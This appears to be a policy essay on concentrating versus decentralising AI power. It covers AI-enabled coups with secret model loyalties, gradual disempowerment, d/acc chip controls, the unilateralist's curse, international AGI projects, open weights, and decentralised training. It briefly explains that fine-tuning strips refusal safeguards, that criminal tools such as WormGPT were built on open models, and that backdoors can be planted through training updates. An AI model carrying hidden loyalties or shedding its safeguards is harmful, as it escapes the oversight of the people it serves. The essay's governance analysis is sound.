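If every benefits authority in a country used the same supplier's model, the supplier's owner could quietly instruct the model to be stricter with one group of claimants. A minister or blackmailer who wanted the same thing would need to pressure only one company. If an update made the model misread a rule about part-time work, every office would start refusing the same valid claims at once. The model would also give the same answer everywhere to questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether caring for a sick parent is a good reason to leave a job.

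With five suppliers of equal size, the faulty update would affect a fifth of the offices. Officials would also notice it sooner, because refusals would jump only in those offices. This is the main practical reason to think that people find mistakes faster in plural systems, but it depends on real differences between the suppliers. If all five had built their products on the same model, the products would share its faults, and comparing them would not reveal those faults.

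### Rulers who no longer need people

A more serious fear is that AI could help a small group take over a country. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, the attempt collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which dependence on soldiers and officials restrains governments. A government that mistreats the people its soldiers come from may lose the army's support, and individual soldiers and officials can refuse particular orders. Automated weapons and policing would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance might let a government break up protests before they grow.

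Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains why a coup would be easier if one project built all the most advanced AI in the West. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.) Without competitors, the project would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so people plotting a coup could have better AI than anyone who might resist them. They could also give the AI secret loyalties, which would make it serve one person whatever its users told it. If there were rival projects, their experts would have the skill and the motive to expose such loyalties, although they might miss a well-hidden one.

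People could also lose control slowly, without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, companies would need people less as workers, people would have less to spend, and governments would get less of their revenue from taxing them. People might then live comfortably but have little say, or, in a worse case, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

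The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. These governments need little tax from citizens, so citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues think the need for an educated workforce helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

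This evidence is suggestive at best. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so dependence on citizens' taxes can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive. But even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police, whereas a heavily automated state might not. The scenario also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Mass unemployment could provoke a political backlash that stopped the process while people still could.

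Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, having more AI companies would not necessarily help. They expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that let AI decide, and states to face the same pressure in defence and administration. More competitors could increase this pressure. Spreading control among companies would protect people from a single tyrant, but not from competition that makes every company and government feel forced to let AI decide. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

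### Spreading power and building defences

Vitalik Buterin's programme d/acc ("decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration") tries to combine decentralisation with protection against dangerous technology. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choosing ones that do not require giving more power to a central authority. Examples include better indoor air filtering, secure software, and open-source vaccines that any modern medical facility could make.

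Buterin thinks decentralisation and defence depend on each other. Decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects a period of conflict that ends in rule by the strongest or by a protector who takes permanent power. He therefore criticises advocates of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. Their approach might prevent a dictatorship, but it would leave a constant risk of catastrophe and offer no good way to stop AI systems from disempowering humanity.

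Buterin also criticises people who would accept central control for the sake of safety, because "the center is often itself the source of risk". His main example is Covid. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, which is a fair illustration of one body's mistake spreading to everyone who relied on it. He also notes that research funded by several governments, which made viruses more dangerous in order to study them, may have started the pandemic. This example is weaker because the origin of Covid is still disputed. A laboratory origin would also support the case for central control, since it would mean that a single careless laboratory was enough to start a pandemic.

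The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who argued that there may not be time to build all these defences. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) follows three years later, nobody can build them all first, so governments also have to slow down the dangerous work.

Buterin first proposes making users, providers and developers legally liable for harm their AI causes. The owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks might also be liable, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large-scale AI chips would keep running only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would cover every chip,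 so no government could exempt its own army.

He presents both measures as temporary and admits they have gaps. Something that takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The chip scheme would also centralise power, although three bodies would share it. Any one of them could stop most of the world's large-scale AI by not signing. But it could not use this power to favour its own side, because its own country's chips would stop too.

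### The case for fewer hands

Opponents of decentralisation point out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. If the model can help people make a biological weapon, every later safeguard has to work against everyone who kept a copy. Where attack is easier than defence, the danger depends mainly on how the least careful or most malicious holder behaves.

Competition also gives developers a reason to cut corners. Forethought's 2024 note adds that a race would make it harder to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when time for safety research would be especially valuable.

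It is also harder for a large group of developers to pause together. Suppose a pause works only if all 20 developers halt, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

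None of this requires bad intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning parties, each able to take some action alone. The action's true value is *V*\*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each party estimates this value with an independent random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. If *F* gives the probability that an error is no greater than a given amount, then a party wrongly takes a harmful action with probability

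*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*),

and the chance that at least one of *N* parties does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Suppose an action would do one unit of net harm, and any party can take it alone if it estimates that the action would be beneficial. If the parties' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, a single party wrongly acts about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one party acts is about 50 percent with four parties and 97 percent with 20. This is called the unilateralist's curse. It occurs even when no party's estimates are biased towards acting, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action is taken.

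In the same model, the number of people involved can be an argument for or against spreading control. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates becomes more accurate, so adding people improves decisions made by pooling judgements. This is why plural systems can be good at finding errors. But the highest estimate also moves further above the truth, so adding people makes decisions worse if any one of them can go ahead regardless of the others.

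Bostrom and colleagues propose that parties in this position hold back more than their own estimates suggest. Each should ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. In one of their examples, a party acting alone should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but one of four parties should do so only if its estimate is above one unit. This helps only if the parties know that others face the same choice and are willing to restrain themselves.

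### Any party may act, or several must agree

Suppose that each of 20 independent parties has a 5 percent chance of acting recklessly in a given period. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent.

Now suppose that five such parties share control of one system, and an action needs the consent of three. A reckless action then requires three, four or five of them to be reckless at once:

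10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.1 percent.

Part of the difference comes from having fewer parties. But if any one of the same five could act alone, the chance would still be 23 percent, about 200 times as high as when three have to agree.

People use "decentralised" for two different arrangements. In the first, many parties each have their own copy of a technology, so none controls what the others do and each can cause harm alone. In the second, several parties hold one system jointly and none can use it without the others. The first raises the risk of reckless action and the second lowers it, so anyone who argues for "decentralised AI" should specify which they mean.

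These figures assume independent errors, but organisations read the same research, hire from the same universities and may ask the same AI model for advice. Suppose that all the parties rely on the same source and make the same choice in a share *s* of cases, and choose independently in the rest. Each party still has a 5 percent chance of being reckless, so the overall chance is 0.05*s* plus (1 − *s*) times the earlier figure.

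| Cases in which all parties choose alike | Any one of 20 may act | Any one of 5 may act | 3 of 5 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 58% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 35% | 14% | 2.6% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Shared errors quickly weaken an approval rule. If the parties choose alike in only one case in ten, the risk under the three-of-five rule is about five times as high as when they choose independently. If they always choose alike, the rule is no safer than approval by a single party.

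Shared errors make reckless action by the 20 separate parties less frequent, because the group behaves more like a single party. But when reckless action does happen, all 20 may act at once. For example, if each runs its own copy of the same model, one flaw could cause every copy to fail on the same day.

Requiring agreement can also block good actions. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, citing the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. If each of five parties independently has a 90 percent chance of approving a necessary step, the step passes 99 percent of the time when three approvals are required, but only 59 percent of the time when all five are.

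It therefore matters which outcome requires agreement. Under Buterin's chip scheme, all three bodies must consent to keep the chips running. If each has a 5 percent chance of signing when it shouldn't, the chips keep running in only about one in 8,000 emergencies. If each also has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 14 percent chance of an unnecessary stop. That trade-off is sensible if an unnecessary stop costs money and wrongly continuing could kill millions of people. The same rule would be bad for a system such as a hospital's computers, where an unnecessary stop could kill people.

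*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, defends acting without everyone's consent. The case for this is good when silence is the greater danger. An employee who discovers that a company has hidden a failed safety test should not need three of five colleagues to agree before telling a regulator. But it is much less convincing for releasing something that nobody can take back.

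### One project or several

One concrete version of the dispute is over how many organisations should build AGI. Forethought's 2024 note compares a single Western project with several competing ones and finds that the effects on safety are much less clear than supporters of either usually assume.

A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain them. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

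Pooling Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to slow down at a dangerous stage of AI development. But China might respond by pooling its own computing power, and a project founded to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

The effect on theft is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more help from the government. But it would also be a more valuable target, and might face more serious attacks before its defences were ready.

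Power concentration is the clearest difference. A single project would face no Western competitor, would have less reason to sell its best AI widely, and would probably work more closely with the government. Its founders could write checks into its charter, but Forethought has seen no plan that seems nearly strong enough to stop the project from ignoring them later. The note tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, and that nobody should be very confident of the opposite.

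Forethought's later proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, tries to supply the missing checks by having several countries own the project. Its model is Intelsat, an international body founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, would ban the largest training runs outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the threshold in California's SB 53.

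The proposed checks include

- a voting rule under which major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members;
- data centres spread across the member countries, with half in the United States;
- switches that let the leaders of every founding member shut the data centres down;
- encrypted weights, with each founding member holding a part.

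With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could settle any ordinary decision alone. A major decision would need at least six of the nine founders to agree. The proposal therefore decentralises only some powers, and how much the other countries controlled would depend on which decisions counted as major. Most of the world's population would have little say, which the proposal allows because the United States probably would not join otherwise.

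The switches and the divided weights matter more than the votes, because a government can ignore a vote but cannot run a model if other countries hold part of the weights. The United States could still try to train a replacement, since it would have half the data centres and might have the contractor's engineers. The proposal also admits that the United States might refuse to let other countries switch off its data centres. As a fallback, each founder would own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

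Supporters of an international project argue that member countries would insist on checks because they fear one another, and that a project with no close rival could slow down without losing its lead. Critics can reply that members would be tempted to cheat, as parties to any treaty are, and that a committee of nine governments would be slow to act in an emergency.

The proposal's author tentatively favoured the idea but has since become more hesitant, for two reasons. AI improving its own software now seems less likely to cause a sudden jump in ability, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what people want. Both weaken the case for giving any project a monopoly. The case would be stronger if the first project to build AGI could become an unofficial world government, which Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers possible if AI progress accelerates enough.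 A project with several owners would then be safer than one with a single owner, provided the owners could really stop one another.

Another design would have one closely monitored project do only the expensive initial training, then pass the model to private companies that would finish it and compete to sell it. This would remove the race at the most dangerous stage and still give customers a choice. But the companies would all depend on one supplier, which could favour some of them or pass the same hidden flaw to all.

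### How far the historical evidence carries over

Bostrom and colleagues' clearest example of harmful unilateral action is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who was optimistic about the result, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Copied weights, like rabbits, are very hard to remove once they have spread. Unlike rabbits, though, a model needs computers and a person to run it, and most models do little harm when they spread. The comparison is useful for a model with a specific dangerous ability but misleading for a tool that summarises benefit claims.

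Cases from physics are less clear-cut. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they believed secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake.

In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an immensely powerful bomb and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build one, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he believed he had overestimated the German threat. His story supports the warning that competitors race against dangers they have misjudged. However, nobody in 1939 could have known that Germany would fail, and if it had succeeded, staying silent would have looked like a mistake.

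Supporters of central control also point to the limited spread of nuclear weapons. Buterin, who generally opposes slowing technology down, counts non-proliferation as a success so far. The comparison best fits the making of advanced AI chips, which takes rare equipment and large factories. It fits finished models poorly because a thief can copy their weights, which isn't possible with a uranium enrichment plant. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. These analogies can mislead both supporters and opponents of central control, since nuclear history includes a secret state project as well as treaties that restrained states.

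Evidence that decentralised AI can work comes mostly from less powerful systems. For the Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives and described nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They found working alternatives everywhere except in chip manufacturing and the training of the most capable models. Many of their sources were describing their own projects, so the study is better evidence that alternatives exist than that they are as safe or as good as concentrated AI. The working systems also do little to settle the argument about catastrophe, which matters most in the two areas where the study found no alternatives.

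### When spreading control helps

Spreading control is most useful when people can undo the mistakes of any one party. If a benefits office tries an unusual model and it performs badly, the office can correct the decisions and pay claimants what they are owed. The damage stays mostly within that office, and other offices can learn from the mistake. But a mistake with a model that can design a pathogen could harm everyone before anyone could learn from it.

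The right arrangement therefore depends on the particular power, and one system may need several different rules.

| Power | Who should be able to use it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a fault or challenging a decision | Any one person | People can investigate a false report, but nobody can investigate a hidden fault |
| Running an ordinary model and adapting it | Each user separately | Mistakes stay small, and variety helps to expose them |
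| Stopping a dangerous system | Any one of a few trusted parties, if a safe fallback exists | A needless stop is usually easier to repair than a disaster |
| Changing a system that many people depend on | Several independent parties together | One reckless or corrupt party cannot act alone |
| Releasing the weights of a model with a dangerous ability | Several independent parties together, with a high threshold | Nobody can reverse the decision |

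Approval by several parties protects people only if those parties would make different mistakes and face different pressures. Three directors whom one shareholder can dismiss are effectively one party, as are three agencies that take advice from the same AI model. A better group would include people with different employers and sources of information, each able to refuse without losing their job.

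Separate parties also need the means to act independently. A benefits authority with two suppliers has little choice between them if only one can read its files. It needs records in a format that both can use, and enough staff to notice when one supplier's drafts get worse. For a small authority, this may cost more than it is worth, and a single supplier could be safer than two that nobody has time to supervise, provided the authority has a strong right to suspend the service.

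Finally, defences have to improve as quickly as the spread of AI makes new attacks possible. Wide access to a model that finds software flaws is much safer if software owners have already used the model to find and repair flaws in their own products. A developer can give defenders access first, but the delay before wider release helps only if they use it to make repairs. Hospitals and small councils are often slow to install repairs, so the date of wider release should depend on how many of them have done so.

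## Putting models and their training in many hands

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights until hospitals and councils have repaired their software, but it cannot take the weights back once it has published them. Publication gives many people control over copies of a model that one company trained. Decentralised training is meant to spread control earlier, by training one model over the internet on computers that belong to many owners. Whether it is wise to spread control depends on the power in question, and neither approach spreads every power.

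### What a developer releases

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, divide an AI system into eight parts, including the chips, the data, the weights, the standing instructions and the people who build it. Each part can be more or less open. They criticise policymakers, who usually mean only the weights when they call a whole model "open" or "closed".

| What the developer provides | What outsiders can do | What they can check |
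|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the code to run them | Run the model on their own computers, adapt it and keep it | How it behaves on any input; whether a provider is really serving this model |
| Training code | Reuse the method, if they have enough compute | The method in detail, though not whether the developer really used it |
| Training data | Train other models on it | Whether it contains their own work, personal information or test questions |
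| Licence | Use the rest legally, within its terms | Nothing about the model |

Many models that their developers call "open source" come without the training data, which outsiders most need to understand what shaped the model. As an example of the harm openness can do, Nobel and colleagues cite an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. Developers had already trained popular image generators on it. But the investigators could search the dataset because it was public, and they could not have searched a company's private one.

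Licences also vary. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use and change a model, even commercially. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, but neither licence has much effect on criminals.

An open-weight model would solve several of the benefits authority's problems. The authority could run it on its own computers, so claimants' files would never leave the building. It could keep the exact version that drafted each decision until the deadline for appeals had passed, and no supplier could replace or withdraw it. Hospitals have similar reasons to consider open-weight models. Nobel and colleagues cite a study in which Meta's Llama 3.1 did about as well as a leading closed model at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital.

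In return, the authority would take over the provider's work. It would have to buy or rent the chips, secure them, test each new version and fix faults itself. A small authority might do better to hire a company to run the open model, since it could move the same model to another company if the first performed badly.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models often trail closed ones by only about three months, though the gap may have changed since. They count models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek among the strongest open ones.

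The delay for a particular skill can be longer or shorter than the average. Software owners who want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model with a new hacking ability need an estimate for that ability rather than for models in general.

Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, so open models are further behind the best existing systems than a comparison of released models suggests. A delay of a few months hardly matters for drafting benefit decisions. The authority would learn more by testing open and closed models on its own past claims than by comparing their general scores.

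### Why nobody can undo a release

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Even if only one person kept a copy, that person could supply everyone else again. Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 only to approved researchers, but someone put the weights on a file-sharing network within about a week.

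Inspectors cannot verify deletion either, because their search could have missed a copy. Barnett points out that this is a problem even for a model its developer never released. A government that destroyed such a model could not prove to a rival that it had done so.

Controlling the use of a finished model is also much harder than controlling its training. By Barnett's figures, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run it. Inspectors who wanted to stop people from using a dangerous model would have to monitor even small groups of chips.

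Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that anyone who wants to run a model for millions of users, or run thousands of copies at once, still needs specialised chips, which are expensive and mostly sit in large data centres. Governments can act at those data centres, which helps against a mass fraud campaign but much less against someone who needs only one copy to help make a weapon.

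Releasing weights also makes ordinary faults permanent. Nobel and colleagues note that a developer cannot update copies of released weights, enforce safeguards on them or prevent harmful uses. They say open-weight models therefore could not have met the safety obligations in the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### What happens to the safeguards

A company that runs its own model can add filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. People who download the weights can run the model without them.

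Other safeguards are part of the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. These are fairly easy to remove, because the training usually teaches a model not to use an ability it still has. A small amount of further training can reverse that, with far less compute than it took to train the model.

Safeguards last longer if the model never learned the dangerous material. A developer can remove it from the training data, and anyone who wants the ability then has to find the material and teach it to the model. This is a real obstacle for someone without expert knowledge. Removing the material is less effective against someone who already has the right documents and can put them in the prompt, and it does not work well for skills such as programming that have both good and bad uses.

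Criminals adapt open models. Nobel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and convincing phishing emails, which its makers built on the open model GPT-J. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore test the model after trying hard to remove its safeguards, because testing only the unmodified model gives little evidence of what a determined user could do with it.

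### Borrowing the reputation of open-source software

Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal, whose messaging app is open source, argues in *Open Source* (2026) that AI companies benefit from the reputation of open-source software, which their products have not earned. Anyone with an ordinary computer can read open-source software, check it and build their own version. Whittaker says such software arguably decentralised power, and people now assume that "open" AI does the same. But building a leading model still takes enormous amounts of data, labour and computing infrastructure, and the companies that have these also control how products reach customers and which technical standards everyone uses.

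Whittaker accepts that open models can be useful. A factory can run one without sending confidential data to a cloud company, and researchers can examine and extend a published dataset. Signal uses a small open model, which runs entirely on the user's phone, to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them.

Being able to use a model is different from being able to build one. An authority with an open-weight model and a few chips can run the model without the infrastructure used to train it. It can also refuse an update, change hosting companies or adapt the model to local law. The supplier of a closed model would not have to allow any of this. Whittaker is right, however, that the authority could not build the next version, so if the developer stopped publishing weights, its model would slowly go out of date. Nobel and colleagues also warn that large companies can use openness to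 strengthen their position, for instance if everyone builds tools around one company's model.

### Training over the internet

Decentralised training is an attempt to answer this criticism by pooling computers that belong to different owners. Kryś and colleagues distinguish it from distributed training, in which one company trains a model across several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. They reserve "decentralised" for training with no central coordinator, and wrote in 2025 that no project had fully achieved this.

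The main technical obstacle is connection speed, because computers that train a model together have to keep exchanging what they have learned. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one full exchange for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about eight days at that speed. Training took around 235,000 updates, so at one exchange per update it would take about 5,000 years.

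The solution is to exchange updates less often and make them much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each round had five steps.

1. All participants start with the same weights, θ.
2. Participant *r* trains its copy on its own share of the data for 30 steps, which takes 20 minutes, and ends with slightly different weights, θ<sub>*r*</sub>.
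3. It calculates the change, Δ<sub>*r*</sub> = θ − θ<sub>*r*</sub>, and adds most of what it left out of earlier messages.
4. It sends only the largest numbers in the result, heavily rounded, and saves the remainder for the next round.
5. Everyone downloads the accepted messages, averages them and subtracts the average from θ, so that all copies match again.

The fourth step saves the most. A participant sends only 64 of every 4,096 numbers. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so the 64 numbers take 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. An exchange took about 70 seconds, so the computers spent 94.5 percent of the time training.

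Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B did worse, with 80.6 percent against 84.3. These results are good evidence that the method works for a model of this size, but they compare it with a model from 2023.

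The run was also less open than "anyone can join" suggests, because every participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in an average round.

Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, made it possible for people to help train a model with ordinary gaming hardware. In *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers report on Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights. They divided the model's layers into seven stages, and each machine held only one. Other machines carried the intermediate results from stage to stage, after compressing them about a hundredfold. Machines with the same stage averaged 5 percent of their weights every 20 steps to keep their copies similar.

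Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines helped train Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The run processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data centre would have, and the model's error stayed close to that of a conventional run.

The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token shows how small these projects are.

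| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | not public | not public | roughly 6 × 10²⁶ |

The figure for Grok 4 is approximate, based on Epoch AI's statement that the largest decentralised runs, at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, used a thousandth of the compute of models like Grok 4. On that basis, Grok 4 took about 1,250 times as much compute as Covenant-72B and about 23,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B. Epoch AI also estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use several times as much compute as Grok 4 did.

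### Catching cheats, and who stays in charge

Covenant-72B's contributors earned rewards for their work, which gave them a reason to fake it, so a program called Gauntlet scored their updates. For a sample of contributors in each round, it measured the model's error on a small batch of text before and after applying each contributor's update, to see whether the update was useful enough to reduce the error.

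Gauntlet also had to catch people who copied someone else's update. It assigned each participant its own training text. An honest update should help most with that text, so a participant whose update helped more with other text got a negative score. The system also rescaled the updates so that nobody could dominate the average by sending enormous numbers. On average, about 24 participants submitted an update each round and the system used about 17. It never used more than 20, so not every rejected update was dishonest or even bad.

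These checks are good at catching laziness and crude sabotage. They would be much less reliable against a patient attacker, because an update could reduce the error on ordinary text while also helping to plant a backdoor. In an open run, that attacker could be a stranger, whereas a company that trains a model alone has to trust only its own staff.

Pluralis relied more on controlling who took part. Its servers checked each machine's memory, its connection and whether it was running unmodified software, then issued a credential that expired unless Pluralis renewed it. Pluralis also decided which stage each contributor would hold. Only the company's own machines ran the first and last stages or calculated the averages. Avraham and colleagues say the run "was not decentralized", though they want later versions to work without a central organiser.

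Covenant AI kept fewer technical powers but still made the main decisions. Its team chose the model's design, the data and the training schedule, and lengthened the schedule when fewer participants than planned took part. The team then did the final training, which turned the model into a chatbot, outside the network. Neither project's paper describes contributors voting on such choices. Contributors to Covenant-72B were paid, and they can also adapt the model, as anyone can, because its weights are public.

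### Models that nobody holds whole

Publishing the weights makes it hard to pay for a large collective training run, because anyone can use the finished model without paying the people who trained it. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose that contributors keep the model permanently divided among them. Customers would pay to use it through the network, and the contributors would share the income.

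Dividing the model into stages does not by itself protect it, because a thief could join, copy one stage, leave, and rejoin under other names until they had copied every stage. Long and colleagues therefore keep changing the stages so that copies taken at different times do not fit together.

Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its results by a matrix *V*, and the next begins by multiplying them by a matrix *U*. The network picks a random invertible matrix *T*, replaces *V* with *VT* and *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*, and then forgets *T*. The model's answers stay the same, because

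(*VT*)(*T*⁻¹*U*) = *VU*.

The same thing works with single numbers. If *V* is 3 and *U* is 5, their product is 15. Multiplying *V* by *T* = 2 and dividing *U* by it gives 6 and 2.5. Changing those numbers the same way with *T* = 4 gives 24 and 0.625. The product is 15 each time, but a thief who took the 6 before the second change and the 0.625 after it would get 3.75. In a real model *T* has thousands of rows and columns, so the thief cannot guess the missing factor.

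Making such a change every 30 seconds slowed a small model by about 3 percent when it was answering questions. When Long and colleagues tried to repair a model assembled from mismatched pieces, they needed at least 60 percent of the compute required to train one from scratch. These results are promising but preliminary, because the experiments used models of up to about 1.5 billion weights and simulated the whole network on one machine. The protection also assumes that most participants are honest.

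If the design works, no government, thief or single participant could seize the model, and nobody could inspect all of it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents people from examining or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants monitor the model's behaviour together and publish the results. Outsiders could then do little more than send the model questions, which is the weakest kind of access an auditor can have. A commitment to the weights would also be awkward, because the weights would change every half-minute while the model's behaviour stayed the same.

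The conflict is only partial, however. The pieces fit together at any given moment, so an inspector could assemble the model if one holder of each stage agreed to hand over their pieces at the same time. The network could also stop the model if every machine holding any one stage switched off. Before the network started, its designers would have to write rules about who may use these powers.

Each contributor to Pluralis-8B held only one stage of the model. But Pluralis ran the first and last stages and stored copies of the others, so the company could presumably assemble the whole model itself.

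### How large decentralised training could become

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year. If that trend and the fivefold annual growth of leading models both continued, decentralised training would catch up around mid-2031. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to catch up before 2030, mainly because the projects will struggle to gather enough computers. It expects bandwidth to be less of a problem.

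Two earlier networks suggest how much computing power such projects might attract. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger over three to six years.

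The higher figure is optimistic. Bitcoin attracts investment because it pays its participants reliably, and nobody has yet shown that a collectively trained model can do the same. Decentralised runs also waste some of their compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model. A company that can afford a data centre therefore has little reason to decentralise its training.

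Smaller projects may be more useful. Kryś and colleagues point out that participants can train on private data without sharing it. For example, twenty benefits authorities could in principle train a shared model on their old decisions while each kept its own files. They would need extra protection, though, because the model updates they exchange can sometimes reveal the data behind them.

### Rules that look for large data centres

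Compute accounting, and most laws based on training compute, work best when a large training run takes place in one large, visible building. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100 chips and is split across 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30 percent more, a government that wanted to break a treaty could easily afford it. Inspectors would then have to watch the smaller sites too.

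Dividing a run can also keep it below a legal threshold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the 2025 draft treaty would require monitoring of runs from 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. A run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly larger than Covenant-72B's, would need monitoring. But its owner could declare it as 58 runs of 10²² FLOP each. None would exceed the monitoring threshold, although together they would produce the same model. Some bank customers similarly split a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report.

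Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think regulators could catch most of this. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest runs, and they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. If they also verified customers' identities and reported large jobs to one regulator, that regulator could add the 58 runs together. Seferis and Fist would count the method as a success even if some developers evaded it, as long as evasion stretched a training run to three years or more, because the resulting model would be out of date.

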